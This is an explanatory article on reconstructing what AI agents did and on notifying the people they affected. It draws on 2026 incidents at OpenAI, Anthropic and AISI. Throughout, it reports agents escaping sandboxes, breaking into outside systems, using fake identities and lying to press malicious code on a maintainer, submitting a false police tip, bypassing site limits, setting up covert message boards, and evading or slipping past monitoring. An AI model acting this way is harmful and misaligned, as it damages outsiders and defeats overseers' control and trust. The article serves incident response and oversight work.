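# Reconstructing what an AI agent did and notifying the people it affected

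## What has to be done when an AI agent affects outsiders?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies use agents to write software, look things up and fill in forms, and AI developers run them in very large numbers to test new models. Sometimes an agent affects people who have nothing to do with its task. It may break into a stranger's server, or send someone a message that they think came from a human. The operator, meaning the developer, testing body or customer running the agent, then has to find out what happened, identify and tell the people affected, and help put things right.

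This became a pressing practical matter between 21 July and 4 August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents in their own tests had acted against real outside organisations.

### From prompt to submitted form

Suppose an operator tests how well an agent handles websites by asking it to try out a town library's contact form. The model only produces text, so a separate program, the harness, connects it to its tools. The harness sends the model its instructions (the prompt), and the model returns some written reasoning (its chain of thought) and a request to load the library's page (a tool call). The harness loads the page and returns its text. The model then produces another tool call to type a name into the first field, and the exchange continues until the model stops or requests that the harness press "submit". The whole attempt, from first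 prompt to stop, is a run. The harness usually stores the run as a transcript, which contains the prompts, the chain of thought, the tool calls and whatever the tools returned.

Operators often put the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that limit what code a model may run and how it can affect anything outside. If the library's page is a copy inside the sandbox, the submitted form reaches no one, but if the page is real and the sandbox has a route to the internet, a librarian receives a message from a person who does not exist. The transcripts of the two runs could look much the same.

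A similar case occurred on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to a site that collects tips on unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the agent filled in the form and sent it. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the agent wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields blank. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

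The false tip is an artefact, the term for anything an agent leaves behind, such as an account, file, message or changed setting. The police department is an affected party, meaning a person or organisation whose systems, data, accounts, identity, time or decisions the agent's actions touched.

### Four cases from 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet from an environment meant to be closed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. The agents had obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to add that the agents had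 also used four accounts on four other services.

Anthropic's most serious cases arose from capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during exercises run with Irregular, a testing firm. In July, Anthropic described the worst damage as the extraction of credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. On 9 September, it added that the agent in the database incident had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and reported that it had notified all affected parties.

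The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but failed. In a follow-up of 23 October, AISI (2026) still reported no real-world harm.

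On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken a set of less serious actions on outside websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

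### The order of work

When an AI agent affects outsiders, its operator has to stop the activity, preserve the evidence, reconstruct what happened, identify the affected parties, notify them, repair the damage and report to the authorities, roughly in that order. Preserving evidence and reconstructing events come from digital forensics, the practice of collecting and examining computer data so that others can check the result. Identifying and notifying the affected parties and reporting to the authorities come from data-breach response, which developed around laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked. Stopping the activity and repairing the damage are part of handling any security incident, and both fields assume they will be done.

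AISI's response shows that an agent can be stopped quickly. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had proposed to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines.

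But ending a run doesn't remove the artefacts, which can go on doing harm, so the operator also has to deal with them. One of the AISI agents had left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts. In one of the capture-the-flag incidents, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic found that 15 real systems had downloaded and run it by then.

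Responders have to preserve evidence before they repair a system, because repairs tend to destroy it. Since May, some of OpenAI's agents had been using an internal software-package service as an improvised message board. When the service failed in early July, the security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board. The people leading that response did not know the board existed, so testing resumed, the agents set up a new board, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days. Nobody can say whether examining the old board carefully would have prevented the intrusion, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. After the intrusion, it deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and restricted access to it, which stops the activity and preserves the evidence.

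Reconstructing an incident means putting the agent's actions in order and checking whether anything similar happened in other runs. AISI checked all 122 runs over the following hours and days, using automated scans of the transcripts and having experts read them. The result is a list of accounts, addresses and files. Somebody then has to identify the people the operator can contact, and often only a third party can do that. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users the agent had dealt with and to remove what it had left behind. GitHub also suspended the account the agent had created, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes in a client alert. Anthropic told the PyPI team about the malicious package and supplied indicators of compromise, details such as file hashes or account names that let others check whether they were affected.

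In practice the steps overlap, and an operator may have to repeat them. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, had found three incidents by the next day, and published within the week. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, so Anthropic had more victims to identify and notify. It attributes the gap partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Disclosing early still seems reasonable, because waiting for a complete search would have left the first three organisations unaware for several more weeks that an intruder had been in their systems.

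### How this differs from an ordinary breach

In an ordinary data breach, a company finds an intruder in its network and is itself the victim. Its own logs cover what the intruder touched, but it may never learn who the intruder was or what they wanted. It notifies its customers because it held their data.

When an AI agent breaks into a system, its operator is the source of the intrusion and has a step-by-step record from the intruder's side, often with written reasoning, which breach investigators rarely get. In the PyPI incident, the transcript shows the model reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package. The operator can also use resampling, which is impossible with a human intruder, to restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, perhaps with an edit,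 and see how often it acts the same way.

Such evidence is easy to over-read. In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. The actions recorded in a transcript are much more reliable evidence than the explanations beside them, and affected parties mainly need to know about the actions.

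The victim may have noticed nothing. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected the intrusion, and the Philadelphia police had a false tip in their site's records for more than eleven weeks without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face's staff, by contrast, had stopped the activity and begun their own forensic reconstruction before OpenAI contacted them. When the victim is unaware, the operator alone decides whether it ever finds out. The operator has an obvious reason to keep quiet, since telling the victim means admitting to the intrusion, and the victim has little evidence to check the operator's account against. Outside review therefore matters more here than in most breaches, and all three organisations have turned to METR for it.

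An agent can also cause harm that breach response was not designed to handle. Claude's tip to the murder site risked wasting detectives' time and, if anyone had believed it, misdirecting an investigation. The open-source maintainer in the AISI case had to deal with several invented people arguing for a piece of malicious code. Neither incident leaked personal data, so a procedure that starts by identifying whose records were exposed would miss both.

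The source of an incident is not always a single organisation separate from the victim. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag incidents, two organisations were on the operator's side, because Irregular had built the test environments and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the internet connection open.

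### Notice, public disclosure and reports to government

A notice is a direct message to an affected party. A public disclosure is an account that anyone can read, and a report to a government goes to officials who may regulate, investigate or help. An operator can do any one of these without the others, although journalists tend to use the word "disclosed" for all three.

Anthropic did all three in October. It notified each agency whose website Claude had acted on, briefed the White House, and published its report. The messages to the agencies were notices, even though the agencies are public bodies, because they received them as affected parties. The White House briefing was a report to government. The published report omitted the organisations' names, which Anthropic said was at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That was sensible, but it meant that people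 who run a website could learn only from a notice, and not from the report, whether Claude had acted on their site.

A notice also has to reach the organisation affected. Anthropic wrote to three organisations in July but had reached only two of them when it went public three days later, so the third could have first learned of its own break-in from a news report that didn't name it. AISI told GitHub before publishing anything.

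Warning a software maker about a flaw lets it fix the flaw, but does not tell the people whose systems an agent entered that anything happened to them. OpenAI gave a vendor such a warning when its agents turned out to have exploited unknown flaws in a commercial product. Security researchers have long done the same with flaws they find themselves.

Public disclosure can reach people nobody would have thought to notify. Anthropic was not affected in the Hugging Face case and had no claim to a notice. It read OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, began searching its own transcripts two days later, and found the three break-ins.

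## What records does an agent leave, and how reliable are they?

An agent that affects an outside system usually leaves traces in several places. The operator has the transcript and often a separate harness log, and the sandbox contains files. Network equipment and cloud providers log what passes through them, and the affected party may have a server log entry. Sometimes there is also an artefact that anyone can look up. These records differ in what they prove and how long they last, so investigators usually need to combine several.

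### The transcript and the harness log

The transcript is normally the best single source. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines, leaves on disk. They copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The transcripts were the richest source. They recorded each tool call with an identifier, the tool's name and its arguments, and a matching entry held the result, which for a shell command could include its running time and exit code.

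Not every harness keeps this much. Gruber and Hilgert point out that an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together, recovered no structured record of tool calls. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a log that covers an action and one from which an auditor can recover it. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, it covers the action, but an auditor can't tell from it whose records the agent read. One missing field can make a class of questions unanswerable. For example, if the harness never logs human approvals, the other entries won't show whether anyone approved a particular email.

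A transcript also records only what passes through the harness. If a tool returns "message sent", the transcript can't show whether anyone received the message. If a tool call starts a script that makes thousands of requests, the transcript may show only that one call.

The harness log separately records when each run and tool call started and ended, and what errors occurred. It usually has less content than the transcript but can be used to check it. OpenClaw's two records share tool-call identifiers, so a call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours, so this check only works for recent calls. It keeps transcripts much longer, and when a user deletes a session, it only renames the transcript file. Other operators keep transcripts for as long as their retention policies allow.

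Both records have weaknesses that ordinary server logs lack. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so in a long run the harness replaces older material with a summary, which OpenClaw marks with a "compaction" entry. From then on the model works from the summary, which may shorten or omit a restriction that earlier appeared in full. OpenClaw also doesn't store the exact text it sent to the model at each step. It assembles that text from instructions, memory files and tool descriptions, any of which may have changed by the time an investigator looks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats the complete inputs to the model as necessary for reconstructing an incident, which seems right, though few older logging tools were designed to record them.

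The written reasoning may be incomplete too. OpenClaw stores whatever the model's provider returns, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypted data that an outside investigator can't read. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access (2026)* describes work on reconstructing a failed model's state from recovered files, undertaken partly because investigators can't count on full access to a proprietary system. An AI developer investigating its own model may have more of the reasoning, but even the full reasoning may not reflect what drove the action.

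Agents can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which have their own transcripts. A search of the main transcript alone will miss much of what the subagents did. In OpenClaw, the parent agent's instructions appear in the subagent's transcript as though a user had written them, so an investigator who read only that file could mistake them for a human's. OpenClaw keeps a register linking parents to subagents, but depending on its settings, it may remove an entry as soon as the subagent finishes or about an hour after creating the entry. The subagent's transcript often stays on the disk after the entry is removed.

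Finally, a transcript can contain false statements. An agent may write that it has deleted a test account when it made no tool call to do so, or repeat a false claim from a web page. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists "hallucinated log artifacts" among the signs of an AI-driven attack. Investigators should therefore check the agent's descriptions of its work against the tool calls, and be wary of any log file the agent could write to.

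### Records outside the harness

The sandbox can fill some of the gaps in a transcript. Its disk may hold the script that the agent launched and the script's output, and its memory shows which programs are still running. It won't show whether a message reached anyone. It is also the evidence most likely to be lost, because operators commonly delete a sandbox when the run ends. A missing file is weak evidence that the agent didn't act, since the same request can leave different traces. When Gruber and Hilgert repeatedly asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a notes file instead.

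Many operators send an agent's web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes requests on the agent's behalf. Its log typically shows which sites the agent contacted and when. If the proxy can decrypt the traffic, it may also log the full page addresses and the content. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes proxy logs as particularly valuable when all traffic has to pass through the proxy. But the logs don't show what an agent did if it found another way onto the internet, which is when the operator most needs a record.

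A network-flow record gives the time of one connection, the addresses at each end and the amount of data that moved, but not the content. It is good evidence that a connection happened, and it doesn't depend on the harness working properly. An address may not identify a single machine, because network equipment often makes many machines appear under one public address. Kent and colleagues note that hundreds or thousands of machines may have used the same address, though the equipment's own logs usually show which one was responsible. If the agent used Tor, as in the AISI case, the record shows the first relay in the Tor network and not the final destination.

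Flow and proxy logs tend to last until storage runs out or a deletion rule applies. Internet providers may keep their usual records for only days or hours, and most require a court order before they hand anything over.

Cloud audit logs cover requests to the cloud provider's control system, such as creating a machine or opening a network port. They can reveal changes that the agent made through a script and never described. They record little of what happened inside a machine, and providers often don't log reads of individual files unless the customer turns that on. Providers generally keep the basic entries for months. The main difficulty with agents is that the log identifies the credential used, and many runs may share one. An investigator then has to separate the runs by time and address. Issuing a new credential for each run would solve most of this with little effort.

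Only logs held by outside services can show that a request arrived and what the service did with it. Claude's transcript, for example, could show that it had submitted the Philadelphia tip, but not what the site did with it. The operator doesn't control these logs. The service may delete them on a schedule the operator doesn't know, and a small organisation may not keep any.

People can examine public artefacts without having to trust the operator. A message on GitHub shows exactly what other users saw, but it may not show which run produced it unless its wording or account name also appears in a transcript. Some artefacts stay up for years, while others, like Claude's package on PyPI, disappear quickly. Investigators should save a dated copy before asking anyone to take an artefact down, provided the delay doesn't put more people at risk.

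### Collecting evidence that others can check

The standard advice on digital evidence predates AI agents but mostly applies to them. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), an internet best-practice document also known as RFC 3227, advises investigators to collect first and analyse later, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Its "order of volatility" runs from the processor and memory through temporary files and the disk to remote logs and archives.

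For an agent, collecting the most short-lived records first means starting with the live sandbox, then the harness's short-lived logs, then proxy and flow records, and then the transcripts and cloud logs. Outside services are hard to place in this order because the operator rarely knows when they delete their records, so it makes sense to ask them early to preserve what they have. Brezinski and Killalea warn against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, which can conflict with the need to stop an agent at once. With a virtual machine, the operator can often stop the agent and preserve the evidence by cutting the machine's network connection and saving a snapshot of its memory and disk before deleting anything.

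Investigators then work on a copy. They check it against the original by computing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Matching hashes show that nobody altered the copy, but not that the original was accurate or complete.

They should also keep a chain of custody, a list of everyone who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), accepts that organisations might not follow formal chain-of-custody procedures in every incident, but still asks them to preserve the integrity and origin of the evidence and of their investigation notes. An agent's operator has more reason than most to follow formal procedures, since the affected party may reasonably ask who has handled the transcripts.

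NIST also tells organisations to consider the cost of keeping the hardware and software needed to read old data. For agents, the software they keep should arguably include the exact model and harness, because investigators can't resample a run without them.

Evidence may also have to cross borders. In the AISI incident, a British body ran the agents and an American company hosted some of what they left behind. ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), is an international standard that aims partly to make exchanging evidence across borders easier. Its 2016 European edition includes an annex on the minimum documentation for transferring evidence.

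Brezinski and Killalea ask investigators to note how far each machine's clock differs from UTC, the world's reference time, and whether each timestamp is in UTC or local time.

### One form, three records and a wrong clock

Suppose that in run 214 an agent submits a real library's contact form to ask about booking a room. Three records survive:

| Record | Time shown (UTC) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
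| Harness log | 14:03:10 | Run 214, tool call 7: submit form at library.example/contact; page returned "Thank you" |
| Flow record | 14:03:10 | Machine 10.0.4.17, leaving as 198.51.100.20, to 203.0.113.9; 2,900 bytes sent |
| Library's web server | 14:04:40 | From 198.51.100.20; form submitted to /contact; success |

The harness log identifies the run, and together with the transcript it shows what the agent typed, but neither shows whether the site was real or a copy. The flow record shows that a machine in the sandbox connected to the library's address. To link that machine to run 214, the investigator also needs a list of which run was using which internal address. The library's log shows that its server accepted the form, but identifies the sender only by the public address that all the operator's sandboxes share.

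The library's clock is 90 seconds fast, which matters because there was more than one run. Suppose run 214 sent the library a harmless enquiry at 14:03:10, correct time, and run 215 sent it an invented complaint about a member of staff at 14:04:40. The library's server logged them at 14:04:40 and 14:06:10. An investigator who doesn't correct for the clock error will wrongly match the 14:04:40 entry to run 215. Run 214 will then appear never to have reached the library, and the 14:06:10 entry will appear to come from an unknown run. The investigator could tell the library that the harmless enquiry never arrived and that an unknown agent sent it something else.

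The flow records ought to raise doubts, since they show exactly two connections. The operator may also be able to measure the error directly. Web servers normally put their own clock time in each response, so if the harness kept the full response to tool call 7, it will contain a time about 90 seconds ahead of the harness's clock. If it didn't, the library can compare its clock with a reliable one, although someone may have corrected the library's clock since.

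### Identifiers that travel with the agent

Matching records by time is error-prone, and several proposals would match them by identifier instead. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI that include standard names for model calls, tool calls and their details. Every step in a task can carry the same trace identifier and a pointer to the step that started it. If the harness passes the identifier on, investigators can tie a subagent's actions to the run that launched it. But by default the conventions leave out prompts and the contents of tool calls, because these may contain personal data. If the operator keeps this default, the trace of run 214 will show when each step happened but not what the agent wrote to the library.

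An internal trace number is also little use to the library, which needs to know whom to contact. Signed web requests could identify the sender. Under HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, the sender signs parts of a request with a private key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. Web Bot Auth, a scheme in development for automated visitors, would let an operator publish its public key so that websites can confirm who sent a bot. The signature identifies whoever holds the private key, so telling runs apart still requires a run identifier or a separate key for each run.

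Signing would have helped most in a case like the Philadelphia tip, where the agent used an ordinary web form. It would help much less with an intrusion, because an agent that writes its own script or bypasses the proxy may send unsigned requests that look like anyone else's. Another proposal gives agents signed tokens that state whom they act for. Nian and colleagues observe that such tokens cover the authorisation but not the rest of what the agent does.

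Logs also need reliable links between their own parts. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents in a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had to cite the labels of the inputs it was relying on, such as "in-3". The researchers then gave 64 cases to two AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked which of the records containing a given value, such as an account number, the agent had cited.

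In 28 cases, the answer depended on a table linking labels to records. In one version of the test, the researchers withheld this table, so the correct response was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet gave an unsupported answer in 26 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. Sonnet guessed correctly in 22 cases, so anyone checking those answers against the full record would have missed the problem. With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 cases and Luna in 21. A simple matching program handled all 64 cases correctly with or without the table.

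The practical lesson is to save the table when exporting a log and to use ordinary software for such lookups. The researchers removed the links deliberately, so the test doesn't measure how often real logs lack them. It also used only one simulated environment and no human investigators, who might guess less or just as much.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An affected party may suspect that the operator has edited its log. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ (2026)*, a system that controls which tools an agent may use, numbers and chains its log entries this way, and a checking program recomputes the chain and reports the first break.

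Someone with full control of the log can still rewrite the whole chain unless an outsider holds a copy of a recent hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes (2026)* also points out that if the operator runs a log that only allows additions, others still have to trust the operator. *NovaFabric (2026)* adds a digital signature and a timestamp from a trusted service to the record of an entire session, building on methods that already protect software downloads and website certificates.

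The added delay doesn't seem to be a good reason to leave records unprotected. Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. They report tests of Aegis, a checkpoint that examines each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. It also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

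The bigger limitation is that an untouched log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder (2026)*, another tamper-evident system, expressly doesn't guarantee completeness, because it can protect only the events that reach it. It also mentions a draft internet standard for chained agent logs, which includes no evaluation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents (2026)* explains that if a harness leaves out a harmful action, the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain, so the log looks just like one from a harmless run. It cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a harness's own log. The log's hash chain revealed none, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

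An investigator can prove that an agent did something from one authentic log entry, but showing that it did nothing else requires independent records that would have recorded any other actions, such as proxy and flow logs. Operators who can afford only one improvement should probably spend the money on those logs before cryptography.

Gaps can also occur without dishonesty. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts, and chaining the entries within each transcript wouldn't have revealed that. A numbered list of every run, kept separately from the transcripts, might have revealed it.

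When logs are missing, investigators have little else to work from. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that somebody with the key can tell which agent in a group wrote which passage. It attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly in the main tests, but only 21 to 24 per cent after the researchers removed all agent names. It also has to be in place before the incident, and it can't recover an action that left no text.

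### Keeping records and protecting privacy

Transcripts often contain personal data, such as a user's private messages or rows from a database that the agent had no right to open. In the second case, the evidence of the intrusion is also a copy of the stolen data. Deleting transcripts early reduces that exposure but also limits what anyone can find later. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, which would have been impossible if it had deleted everything after 90 days.

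*aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each log entry separately from its metadata and erases the contents when the retention period ends. The hash chain covers the decisions and a fingerprint of the contents, so it can still be verified after the erasure. An investigator could later prove that an agent had made a certain tool call but not recover what it wrote. Whether the investigator could also find the affected party depends on whether the destination address survives, so it is worth keeping the time, destination, credential and run identifier for much longer than the contents.

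The operator can also limit who sees the full record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators more complete ones where a case merits it. Brezinski and Killalea recommend tightly restricting access to the evidence and making any unauthorised access detectable. Once an operator suspects an incident, it should suspend automatic deletion of records from every run that might be connected, including runs that look harmless so far.

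## How are incidents found when no victim has complained?

Operators often have to discover incidents themselves, because the people affected may notice nothing or may not know whom to contact. In the AISI case, a GitHub user did publicly call the agent's code malicious, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent denied it, then replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. The user was complaining to an invented developer and had no obvious way of knowing that AISI was responsible.

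Operators can find these incidents through live alerts or by searching stored transcripts. A live alert is an automatic warning from software that monitors systems as they run. It can arrive in time to limit the harm, but it only covers what somebody thought to watch for. Operators can search the transcripts for anything recorded in them, including kinds of harm nobody had considered when the agent ran, but they do this days or months later.

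### Live alerts

AISI's alert for Tor traffic on 28 July allowed staff to contain the incident within an hour, but agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built to watch the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions, and the alert might never have gone off if it had found another way round them.

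The alert also pointed to only one test machine, so staff had to review every run to find the other cases. Apart from stopping the runs, its main value was prompting that review.

OpenAI had more warnings and responded less well. The first message on the improvised message board on the company's software-package service dated from 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. A Washington Post story, excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks, which is roughly consistent with these dates.

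On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for ways to connect to them. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents had obtained administrator access to the package service the day before.

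Late on 4 July, agent activity overwhelmed the service, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account, add-ons that could run commands, and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They preserved its storage and rebuilt the service, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later.

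The responders therefore understood much of what they were seeing. But their leaders did not see why communication between agents mattered, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The setting probably made the warnings easier to dismiss, because agents in a hacking evaluation have to probe machines, so an alert about probing has an innocent explanation.

OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier. It says that its current monitoring, which examines agents' chains of thought as well as their actions, would have sent its security team an urgent call more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI already understood the incident when it made this claim, and on 27 June people received a warning and let the run continue. A new rule may matter more. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious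 alert is false. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would presumably have stopped the run.

An alert about separate activity eventually exposed the Hugging Face intrusion. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving internal research accounts, which came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not connect this activity to the intrusion until 20 July.

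All of these alerts came from monitoring the operator's own machines and networks, but an agent can harm an outsider without doing anything unusual on them. The false Philadelphia tip, for example, was a single form submission on an ordinary website, and the police learned of it only in October.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live check that the company has since introduced to look more directly for agents getting out. During internal evaluations, it runs a classifier, a program that decides whether activity looks suspicious. When the classifier detects an agent aggressively probing its sandbox or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In later tests, Anthropic found that the new monitors reliably caught the behaviour behind its own break-ins.

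This would help less in an evaluation like AISI's, where the agents were allowed to go online. In that case, the monitor has to know which sites and systems the agent may access, and Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to give their monitors that information.

### Searching stored transcripts

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare incidents. The company's July search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, and a random one-in-ten sample would have had about a 50% chance of missing all six.

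The search covered cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents. Two involved a single run each, and in the other, four separate runs attacked the same company. The earliest activity dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the material quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access, and staff noticed only when they gathered files for METR in August. Preparing files for an outsider is a useful check on a search because someone has to work out which files should be there.

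Anthropic then scanned the missing set and found the fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this, and it tried seven more times during the run. It went on to break into an outside organisation's system, change its settings and read one person's personal information. A simple alert for runs in which the model repeatedly tries and fails to stop might have caught the incident in January, about seven months before Anthropic found it.

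Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations. At the end of August, it reported no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandboxes to reach outside systems. The monitors did reveal several sandbox faults that models had used without compromising anything outside. Searching is useful even when it turns up no serious incident, because the operator can fix faults like these before they lead to one.

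After the January incident was discovered, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, along with training environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed.

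The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, but it did not rule out less severe ones. A month later, Anthropic disclosed the milder actions on outside websites, including the Philadelphia tip.

AISI has also been auditing its past evaluations. iTnews reported that the institute had so far scanned about 40,000 transcripts, containing close to four million messages, but did not report any results.

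The time it took operators to find out varied from days to months:

| Activity | Began | Operator found out | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions in AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | Alert about Tor traffic |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Alert about other agent activity, then an investigation |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April or later | 24 July | Search of 141,006 runs |
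| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Search of the transcripts missed in July |

This comparison makes alerts look better than they are. They appear much quicker, but an incident that sets off no alert can't be counted as a failure of alerting until someone finds it by searching the transcripts.

### How a search misses an incident

A search can miss an incident because the transcript was not in the set searched or because the classifier did not flag it. Finding out which happened helps because the remedies are different.

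Anthropic's July search missed the January incident because it never covered the transcript. Anthropic had chosen which runs to search based on where it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Those beliefs were unreliable, since the break-ins had happened because Anthropic wrongly thought certain environments were closed. Records of actual network traffic would have been a safer basis. A numbered list of all runs would also help.

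OpenAI had a similar problem keeping track of its own models. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another, little-used version. Operators at this scale can evidently lose track of some of their models, and they won't search the transcripts of a model they don't know about.

The transcripts that investigators already have may point to missing ones. In the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the agent found accounts in the victim's system with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them, and three other runs of the same exercise had attacked the same company. If investigators can't match such an account to any known run, they may have missed a run, or another operator's agent may have accessed the system.

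A classifier can read a transcript and still not flag it, partly because the harmful part may be short. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions attacking its assigned target before it found and attacked a real company. The first four-fifths of that transcript would have looked like an ordinary exercise.

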